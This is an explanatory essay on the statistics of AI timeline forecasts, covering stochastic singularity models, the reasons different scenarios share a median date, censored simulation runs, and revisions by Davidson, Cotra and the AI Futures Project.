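Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that once AI is better than people at designing AI, its growth is proportional to the square of its level, *A*. Doubling the level quadruples the progress per period. Random variation grows in the same way:

change in A = k × A² + σ × A² × shock

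Without shocks and with a starting level of 1, *A* becomes infinite after 1/*k* periods. When Kendiukhov simulated the version with shocks, setting *k* and σ both to 0.05, the explosion came 25 to 200 periods after the start, and some runs had not exploded when the simulation ended at 200. With *k* = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, *A* would explode after 100 periods without shocks, but the simulated paths did not explode in any reasonable time. He concludes that large fluctuations can cancel the singularity.

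The reason is a stronger form of the convention problem above. The equation fixes the average growth of the level, so the typical path falls short, and here the shortfall increases with the level. The average growth of the natural logarithm of *A* is

k × A − σ² × A² / 2

which turns negative when *A* exceeds 2k/σ². In the simulation with *k* = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, that happens at only twice the starting level. Above it, the typical path shrinks.

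In the exact, continuous-time version of this equation, the explosion never happens for any volatility above zero, because the correction outweighs the feedback once the level is high enough. The explosions in the simulation either come from its discrete time steps or are very large finite values. Population biologists know the effect well. *Stochastic Population Dynamics Driven by Levy Noise* (2011) credits Mao, Marion and Renshaw with showing that noise can suppress a population explosion, and Góra's *Population explosion suppressed by noise* finds that even a tiny amount can be enough.

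The result depends, though, on which rule sets the size of each shock. Kendiukhov uses the Itô rule, which bases it on the level just before the shock. The main alternative, the Stratonovich rule, uses the average of the levels before and after. Under that rule, 1/*A* follows an ordinary random walk that drifts down towards zero, and *A* becomes infinite when 1/*A* reaches zero. The inverse Gaussian law then gives the date of the explosion itself. With *k* = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the explosion is certain, its mean date is 100 periods, and half the paths explode within 68. Under the Itô rule, the same equation and parameter values produce no explosion. Ross and colleagues also found that noise stopped stabilising their system under the Stratonovich rule. This dependence on the rule is a good reason not to treat the cancelled singularity as a finding about AI.

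#### Improvements that only add

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) models the randomness differently, treating progress as a series of separate improvements that each multiply capability by the same factor. Improvements arrive at random times, at an average rate proportional to capability to the power 0.39, so doubling capability raises the rate by 31%. The paper takes the exponent from a working paper on automated AI research and assumes that capability initially doubles every four and a half months.

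If the improvements are infinitely small, the randomness disappears and capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With larger improvements the date has an exact distribution, shown here in months:

| Each improvement adds | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
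| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Many small improvements average out, so the date hardly varies. If progress instead comes in a few big steps, the date depends mainly on how long the first few take to arrive. The mean date is also later, because progress cannot speed up until the first big step arrives. Nobody has measured how big a typical improvement in AI is, and Li and colleagues offer their dates only as illustrations.

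In this model, randomness affects when the explosion happens, but not whether it does, because the paper explicitly assumes that every improvement is positive. In Kendiukhov's model, shocks can reduce capability, and the possible losses grow with the square of the capability level. Neither paper tests its assumption against data. For the best available AI system, the assumption that every improvement is positive seems closer to the truth, since a failed training run wastes time and money but leaves the previous model intact. Real setbacks would mostly slow progress, and neither model's shocks represent such slowdowns.

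The disagreement also matters less for a threshold forecast than for a forecast of a singularity, because a threshold is a finite level. In the exact form of Kendiukhov's equation, capability fluctuates forever but still reaches every finite level eventually, though perhaps very late. Li and colleagues also show that capability never becomes infinite in their own model if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it can speed up research, however short the delay. With a three-month delay and no randomness, growth is still explosive in practice, and the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months.

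#### Forecasting from inside an explosion

In the model of Li and colleagues, uncertainty about the time left shrinks in months as the explosion approaches, but not as a share of the time left. Each improvement speeds up all later ones by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a faster version of the whole. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. These multiples are the same whether the explosion is two years or two weeks away.

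A government that needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place, and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The model begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a government that started on the first day would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

Random variation also makes acceleration hard to notice. Kendiukhov found that in runs with high volatility, self-accelerating growth could be mistaken for ordinary exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer, who sees every improvement and knows the initial pace, would need to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer needs to see 130 improvements, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the explosion. If each improvement doubles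 capability, the observer needs to see only nine, but these take 17.3 months and leave less than two months.

These figures assume that the strength of the feedback is known. The working paper behind the model gives a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the ratio that determines it, and an explosion requires a ratio above 1. Using a distribution that matches this range, Li and colleagues put the chance of an explosion at 74%. Among the cases that explode, the median time in the smooth model is 17.3 months, close to the original 16.65, but the mean is infinite because the ratio is barely above 1 in some cases. The chance that an explosion takes more than five years is 15%. When the ratio is known and each improvement doubles capability, the chance of random timing alone causing such a delay is about 0.01%.

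## Why different scenarios give the same median date

Suppose a forecaster simulates fast investment, business as usual and heavy regulation, and the median date is 2028 in all three. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. The scenarios differ in important ways.
2. Their median dates agree.
3. Therefore the date is robust.

Getting the same median date from different scenarios suggests a robust forecast only if the scenarios changed inputs that could have moved the date, and by enough to have a visible effect. Two scenarios can differ in who builds the first very capable system, or in how carefully the builders test it, and still have the same distance to the threshold and the same growth rate.

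Scenarios run through a single model usually share a starting level, a threshold and a formula, so they would agree just as easily if the date were wrong. Agreement between separate methods is better evidence. Sarma and colleagues give some weight to the shift towards earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but add that each method has serious limitations.

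### Three scenarios that all give 2028

The table applies three growth adjustments to the common example, starting on 1 February 2027. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Scenario | Growth rate | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | × 1.2 | January 2028 | December 2030 |
| Business as usual | × 1.0 | March 2028 | September 2031 |
| Heavy regulation | × 0.8 | June 2028 | November 2032 |

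At the near threshold, all three growth rates give 2028 when dates are reported only by year. At the far threshold, they give 2030, 2031 and 2032. The two columns differ only in the number of doublings, not in regulation or investment.

Even the near crossings share a calendar year only for some start dates. If the forecast starts two months earlier, on 1 December 2026, they fall in November 2027, January 2028 and April 2028. The three near crossings always span 5.6 months, so they fall in the same calendar year for slightly more than half of the possible start dates in a year.

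The near column still shows that if growth is certain to stay within 20% of the baseline, the crossing date is uncertain by only about half a year. But this result holds only for growth changes of up to 20%. Halving the growth rate moves the near crossing to May 2029, and raising the threshold tenfold moves it to April 2029.

Climate forecasts show the same pattern. Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C* gives dates from an earlier report by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scenarios that keep warming well below 2C passed 1.5C around 2033, and stricter ones that only slightly overshoot 1.5C passed it around 2035. This near-term date hardly depends on the scenario, even though emissions policy affects the climate.

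### What makes the dates agree

Scenarios can give the same median date because the threshold is close or because the dates are rounded. Slower growth adds the same delay to every doubling, so the dates differ little when the threshold is only a few doublings away. Asking for dates to the month and for a second, more distant threshold makes the difference easier to see.

Scenarios may also give the same median date because they diverge only after the milestone is reached. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares a scenario in which OpenAI's computing power keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate with one in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays a one-week time horizon by about two years and moves a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, it delays the one-month horizon by seven years. The two scenarios would have given nearly the same date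 for a milestone reached before 2028, so comparing those dates would not have shown the later delays.

The size of these delays depends on the model's assumptions. The model treats computing power as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by AI researchers alone. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference. If computing grows half as fast, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for diminishing returns to computing matters far more, lengthening the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. However, the evidence for diminishing returns is weak, since it comes from two families of models.

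Suppose a "stable" scenario gives the growth rate a 10% spread and a "turbulent" one gives it a 60% spread around the same central rate. In the common example, both have a median near crossing of 13.5 months, but the 10th-to-90th percentile range is 12 to 15 months in the stable scenario and 6 to 29 months in the turbulent one. Someone who needs a year to prepare faces very different risks in the two scenarios, but the median doesn't show the difference.

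On a superexponential curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, high thresholds are all crossed shortly before that date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon grows from 250,000 hours to 2.5 million in only 2.7 months. Two forecasters who use this curve will therefore give nearly the same date even if one requires a horizon of 250,000 hours and the other requires 2.5 million. That date still depends heavily on the doubling times, so their agreement does not make it robust.

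Scenarios can have the same median date because their labels were added after the dates were simulated. A modeller might simulate 10,000 crossing dates from one set of inputs, then label 3,000 of the runs "heavy regulation" because she thinks regulation has a 30% chance. Those runs are a random sample of all the runs, so they have nearly the same median. With a 30% spread in the growth rate, their near median would typically differ from that of the full set by only about three days. She can check for this problem by raising the probability of regulation to 100%. If the overall median doesn't change, regulation wasn't used to calculate the dates.

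### Counting only the runs that crossed

Scenarios can also give the same median date because the modeller leaves out the slow runs. Some runs will not have crossed the threshold when the simulation ends. Taking the median only over runs that did cross excludes the runs in which a scenario had its largest effect.

Suppose the simulation of the far threshold stops after 60 months. The growth rate has a 30% spread in each scenario, and there are no monthly shocks.

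| Growth rate | Median of all runs (months) | Share crossing within 60 months | Median of runs that crossed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.2 | 46.4 | 80% | 43.1 |
| × 1.0 | 55.7 | 60% | 47.6 |
| × 0.8 | 69.7 | 31% | 51.4 |
| × 0.5 | 111.5 | 2% | 55.3 |

Halving the growth rate delays the true median by almost five years but the selected median by less than eight months. With a start on 1 February 2027, the selected medians for the three slower rates all fall in 2031. Slower growth shows up instead in the share of runs that cross, which drops from 60% to 2% (third column).

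Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a statistics tutorial, warns that keeping only the observed events makes the typical time look too short. Recording the study's end date as the event date does the same. The tutorial recommends the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses the fact that in an unfinished case the event had not happened by the time observation stopped.

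If every simulated run stops in the same month, the modeller can correct the median by counting each unfinished run as later than that month. When growth is 0.8 times the baseline, fewer than half of the runs cross the threshold within 60 months, so she should report the median as "more than 60 months". She can also report a median for only the runs that crossed, if she labels it as conditional and gives their share of all runs.

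### Checks for a reader

Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to stress-test influential forecasting models, publish the sensitivity analyses and compare the predictions with what happens. A reader can ask for a much smaller set of results:

1. the date with the threshold ten times higher
2. the date with the growth rate halved
3. the 10th and 90th percentiles alongside the median
4. the share of runs that never cross before the simulation ends
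5. the date when several inputs change together, as well as one at a time

Under steady exponential growth, raising the threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doubling times to the wait, and halving the growth rate doubles the wait. Kwa and colleagues made similar calculations for OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while halving the measured horizon would add only 0.6 years.

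Departures from these expectations help explain why different scenarios give the same median date. If a tenfold higher threshold adds much less than 3.3 doubling times, growth is probably accelerating towards a finite-time limit. If halving the growth rate falls far short of doubling the wait, the modeller may be dropping the slow runs, or the change may not affect the part of the model that produces the dates. A departure can also have a legitimate cause, such as a slowdown that begins late in the forecast.

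The fifth check is needed because the effects of separate changes are not additive. At the far threshold in the common example, raising the threshold tenfold adds 13.3 months and halving the growth rate adds 55.7, for a sum of 69 months. Making both changes together adds 82.3 months, because the extra doublings also take twice as long.

Changes to different assumptions can also cancel out. Raising growth to 1.24 times the baseline and making the threshold ten times higher gives the same far date as the unchanged example. A forecaster who believes that AI is progressing faster but has further to go may therefore report the same date as before, even though either belief alone would move it considerably.

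In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's successor to its *AI 2027* model, two changes in assumptions nearly cancelled out. With one forecaster's settings, the model gave 2029 as the date for an Automated Coder. Replacing superexponential growth of the time horizon with exponential growth moved the date to 2034. Also using the more recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. Comparing only the first and last dates would hide the five-year effect of changing the shape of the curve.

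### The checks on Davidson's simulation

Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated the automation of all cognitive work. Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, which speeds up research on software and chips and so makes effective compute grow faster.

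The threshold is the effective compute needed to train AGI, which here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's median estimate of this requirement was about 10^36 calculations using 2020 algorithms. He ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, then did the same with a median requirement of about 10^31. The table shows when AI could first readily automate all cognitive tasks. Years are in decimals, so 2043.3 is the spring of 2043.

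| Percentile | Requirement about 10^36 | Requirement about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

The model gave these dates in 2023. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data.

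Lowering the median requirement by a factor of 100,000 moves the 10th percentile by less than three years, the median by almost ten and the 90th percentile by at least 45. The 10th percentile moves least because AGI is close in the earliest runs under either assumption.

Davidson also reports three single runs in which AGI requires 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 effective FLOP. Full automation comes in 2038, 2044 and 2050, an average delay of about two years for each tenfold increase in the requirement. Raising the requirement alone would probably cause a longer delay, because these runs also widen the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap is a factor of 10^3 in the first run, 10^4 in the second and 10^6 in the third. For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap makes AGI arrive *sooner*, because useful automation starts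 earlier and has longer to speed up research. The wider gap therefore offsets part of the delay from the higher requirement.

Davidson assumed that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years. He estimated that assuming faster doubling would make the forecast date for AGI two to five years earlier. He did not publish the effect of halving the growth rate, which would not necessarily double the wait because the model includes feedback.

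In the first set of runs, at least a tenth had not reached full automation by 2100. Davidson includes these runs in the table of dates, so its 90th percentile is "2100 or later". He excludes them from his figures for takeoff speed, the time from 20% to 100% automation, and labels those figures as conditional on full automation by 2100. The median takeoff time is 2.9 years. Including the excluded runs would probably have raised it, since takeoff in his model tends to be slower when AGI is harder to develop.

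He also discarded any initial draw of the inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, and redrew everything except the AGI requirement. This lowered the median gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000. Discarding these draws was reasonable because they contradicted what anyone could observe in 2023. Runs in which AGI arrives after 2100 contradict no observation, and dropping them would only make the forecast earlier.

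In his parameter-importance analysis, Davidson moved each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked the AGI requirement first, followed by the gap, the penalty for having more researchers work in parallel, and the improvement in software from each doubling of research spending.

According to the instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code behind the simulation, the sensitivity analysis ranks inputs by how much they change the length of takeoff. This ranking doesn't show how much each input changes the date of AGI. The distinction matters most for the gap, because narrowing it makes takeoff faster but AGI later. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the sensitivity analysis "superficial", and the analysis cannot detect effects that appear only when two inputs change together.

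The 10,000 runs vary the inputs simultaneously, and Davidson linked those he expected to move together. If spending on AI software grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware usually does too, and a high AGI requirement tends to come with a wide gap and slower growth in investment. These links widen the range of dates when the inputs push the date the same way, as a high requirement and slow investment growth do, and narrow it when they push in opposite directions, as a high requirement and a wide gap do. Davidson thought he had probably made the links too strong, which would make the most extreme results too common.

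## Which assumptions moved published forecasts

In most of the large revisions to AI timeline forecasts since 2020, a change in the assumed growth rate moved the date more than a change in the starting level or threshold.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, the best-known AI timeline forecast of the early 2020s. It was a threshold forecast with computing power as its measure:

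1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. Nobody knew, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain.
2. Estimate how fast the effective compute available for training grows.
3. Find the date when the available amount reaches the required amount.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 calculations to train. Cotra's median date for AGI came out around 2050.

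Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare Cotra's growth inputs with Epoch AI's later figures. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She did not account for training runs getting longer, and she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure is 200%, or a tripling. Epoch estimates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, from about 3.6-fold growth in computing power multiplied by a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms.

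A simplified calculation with constant growth shows how much errors in the assumed growth rate shift a forecast. Davidson's median requirement of 10^36 calculations is 10^13 times the number used to train GPT-3, or 43 doublings.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10^13-fold | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 32.7 | 7.5 |
| 4.7-fold | 19.3 | 4.5 |
| 10.7-fold | 12.6 | 2.9 |

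The first row is the average rate that leads from 2020 to 2053, the median date that the retrospective gives for Cotra's model. The second combines Epoch's figure for growth in computing power with Cotra's figure for growth in algorithms, and the third uses Epoch's figures for both. The slowest and fastest rates give dates 20 years apart over the long distance, but less than five years apart over a 1,000-fold distance.

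If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Cotra's forecast would be 20 years too late only if it overestimated the compute requirement by a factor of about 100 million.

The retrospective attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. But in this calculation, that input accounts for only about seven of the 20 years. The other 13 years imply that Cotra's model also had slower long-run growth in computing power or a requirement above 10^36.

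Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found the opposite: gains were much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. On a logarithmic scale, a little under a third of the error in this input came from her adjustment and the rest from her choice of source.

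Nobody can score the 2050 date yet because AGI has not arrived. Astral Codex Ten also judges, from impression rather than measurement, that Cotra's guesses about the requirement fit how far AI still seems to have to go.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times within a year. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its *AI 2027* model had, mainly because the group assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Since then the dates have moved earlier. The table shows median dates for Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead.

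| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029, so his date for this milestone moved forward by roughly a year in November. Comparing the last row with the others in his column hides that change because they measure different milestones.

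### April 2026: a shorter doubling time

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the changes behind the April dates. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one.

Under plain exponential growth, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months cuts the remaining wait by 27%. Lowering the requirement by a factor of three removes another log₂(3), or 1.6, doublings, which would take about six months at the new rate.

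In April 2026, Kokotajlo's previous forecast of late 2029 was about 43 months away. The shorter doubling time removes 12 months and the lower requirement removes another six, leaving 25. That gives May 2028, close to his published median of mid-2028. By this calculation, the doubling time accounts for two thirds of the change.

The close match is partly luck, because growth can accelerate in Kokotajlo's model. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about an hour, and reaching three working years from there takes 12.6 doublings. At a steady 5.5 months each, those doublings would take almost six years, but Kokotajlo's old date was much closer than that because of the acceleration. The last doublings on an accelerating curve are quick, so lowering the requirement saves less than six months, and the doubling time probably accounts for more than two thirds of the shift in his forecast.

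Lifland shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, which cuts the wait by 18%. This accounts for about 13 months of the year and a half by which his median moved earlier. The forecasters also switched to METR's newer task suite and added recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

Kokotajlo had better evidence for assuming a faster trend than for lowering the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. METR's new task suite and the latest models supported the faster trend, although the fitted rate depends on which years a forecaster includes. He lowered the requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That may be a sound judgement, but no measurement shows that a one-year horizon is enough.

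### August 2026: two new anchors

By August, Lifland and colleagues wanted alternatives to the time horizon because the threshold was unclear and people disagreed strongly about how much the horizon's growth would accelerate. They therefore added coding uplift and revenue as other ways to place the threshold.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1, the extra speed. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

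crossing time = log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The average in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey was 4. Survey results had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) had doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened that doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and then to five months, partly deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

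The next table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change | Months to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder at 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues prefer this method because the required uplift is much less uncertain than the required time horizon. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the central value in their full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. Uncertainty about present uplift now matters more. Estimates range from 1.04 to 4, which is more than six doublings of extra speed (uplift minus 1), and this range moves the date by two and a half years.

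Revenue, the other new anchor, reflects what customers pay for AI's work rather than how it performs on tests. Companies know their revenue far more precisely than their coding uplift. The threshold is again hard to set, because no particular revenue obviously corresponds to an Automated Coder.

The forecasters estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs in three ways, using time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This agreement is better evidence than agreement between scenarios, because the three methods use different data. However, the same model then calculates when companies will have that much compute, so an error in its growth rate would shift all three dates together.

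The forecasters' ranges also differed far more than their medians. Their 10th percentiles for an Automated Coder all fell between January and June 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

### November 2026: faster progress at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

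The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but warned that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR gave those answers little weight.

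Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that its staff found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He defended the redactions, saying details could help others go faster.

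METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later acceleration look larger than it was. But further automation of research could speed up progress again.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the part of the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The estimate surprised most forecasters. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

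All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They cite METR's report as the largest reason.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive the forecast date is to the factor of two. In November 2026, the end of 2028 was about 26 months away. Doubling the rate of progress halves that time, which gives December 2027. A factor of 1.3 gives July 2028, and a factor of 3 gives July 2027. These dates leave out any further acceleration, which would make them earlier. They also count some speed-up twice, because Kokotajlo's earlier forecast already included help from AI.

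Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of their own:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
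| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing because it depends on a few extreme runs. The observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, so either the observation or the model may be wrong, but keeping only the matching runs assumes that both are right. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They had not settled on an explanation for the model's error when they published, and they warned that the new modelling might contain mistakes.

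The simpler methods do not depend on those extreme runs, and all but one give 2027. But they cover only a few months of unusually fast progress at one company, and two use figures that Anthropic or its staff reported.

### Slower progress on real tasks

Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. OpenAI published monthly success rates on its own research tasks in September 2026 and extended them in November, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. Naam uses these data to calculate the 80% horizons of 16 and nine minutes described earlier. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

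He makes two claims, one about the level of the horizon and one about its growth. The table shows the crossing times, in months, when each claim is applied to the common example.

| Change | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55.7 |
| Start 33 times lower | 33.7 | 75.9 |
| Start 100 times lower | 40.1 | 82.3 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 27.1 | 111.5 |
| Doubling time 19 months | 64 | 265 |

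If only the level is wrong, even a factor of 100 delays every date by 27 months. Slower growth delays the far threshold much more. A doubling time of 19 months lengthens that wait from under five years to 22 years.

The level claim has good support. Naam notes that METR and *AI 2027* also expected a gap between benchmark tasks and real work, though a smaller one.

Naam bases the growth claim on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon from June to October. OpenAI's success rates for March and October, on tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, allow a rough check over a longer period. Fitting a logistic curve through the two points for each month, with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

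| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The task horizon at 80% success grows very slowly, as Naam argues, while the horizon at 50% success has a doubling time only a little longer than the four months in the common example. The two rates differ because the success curve became flatter. OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so occasional failures on short tasks keep the 80% horizon low.

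This check is crude, because a logistic curve can always fit two points exactly and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Still, it suggests that Naam's growth claim applies mainly to work that has to be dependable. A forecaster whose threshold is a 50% horizon should give the claim less weight than one who needs 80%.

Naam's data do not directly contradict METR's estimate, because they cover real tasks at OpenAI and Google, while METR studied progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic. Anthropic has not released comparable data, which is why Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

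He also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change. If Anthropic was catching up, its growth rate is too high to use in forecasting when the leading system, from any company, will cross a threshold.

### Forecasts that have come due

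Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results. Most of the respondents with experience in the field had worked in it for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

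| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

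The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold from the true total. Applying 3.4-fold growth to the correct starting figure gives $22 billion.

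Over that one year, the outdated starting point and the low growth rate contributed about equally to the forecast's error. Over five years at the same rates, the outdated starting point would still make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.4, but the low growth rate would make it too low by a factor of more than five.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well on one-year forecasts, so accuracy on those forecasts doesn't show whose long-term dates are right. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think high scores are weak evidence of how close human-level machines are.

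The AI Futures Project has also compared the pace of real events with its *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026 it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70 to 90% as fast. In November it estimated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research.

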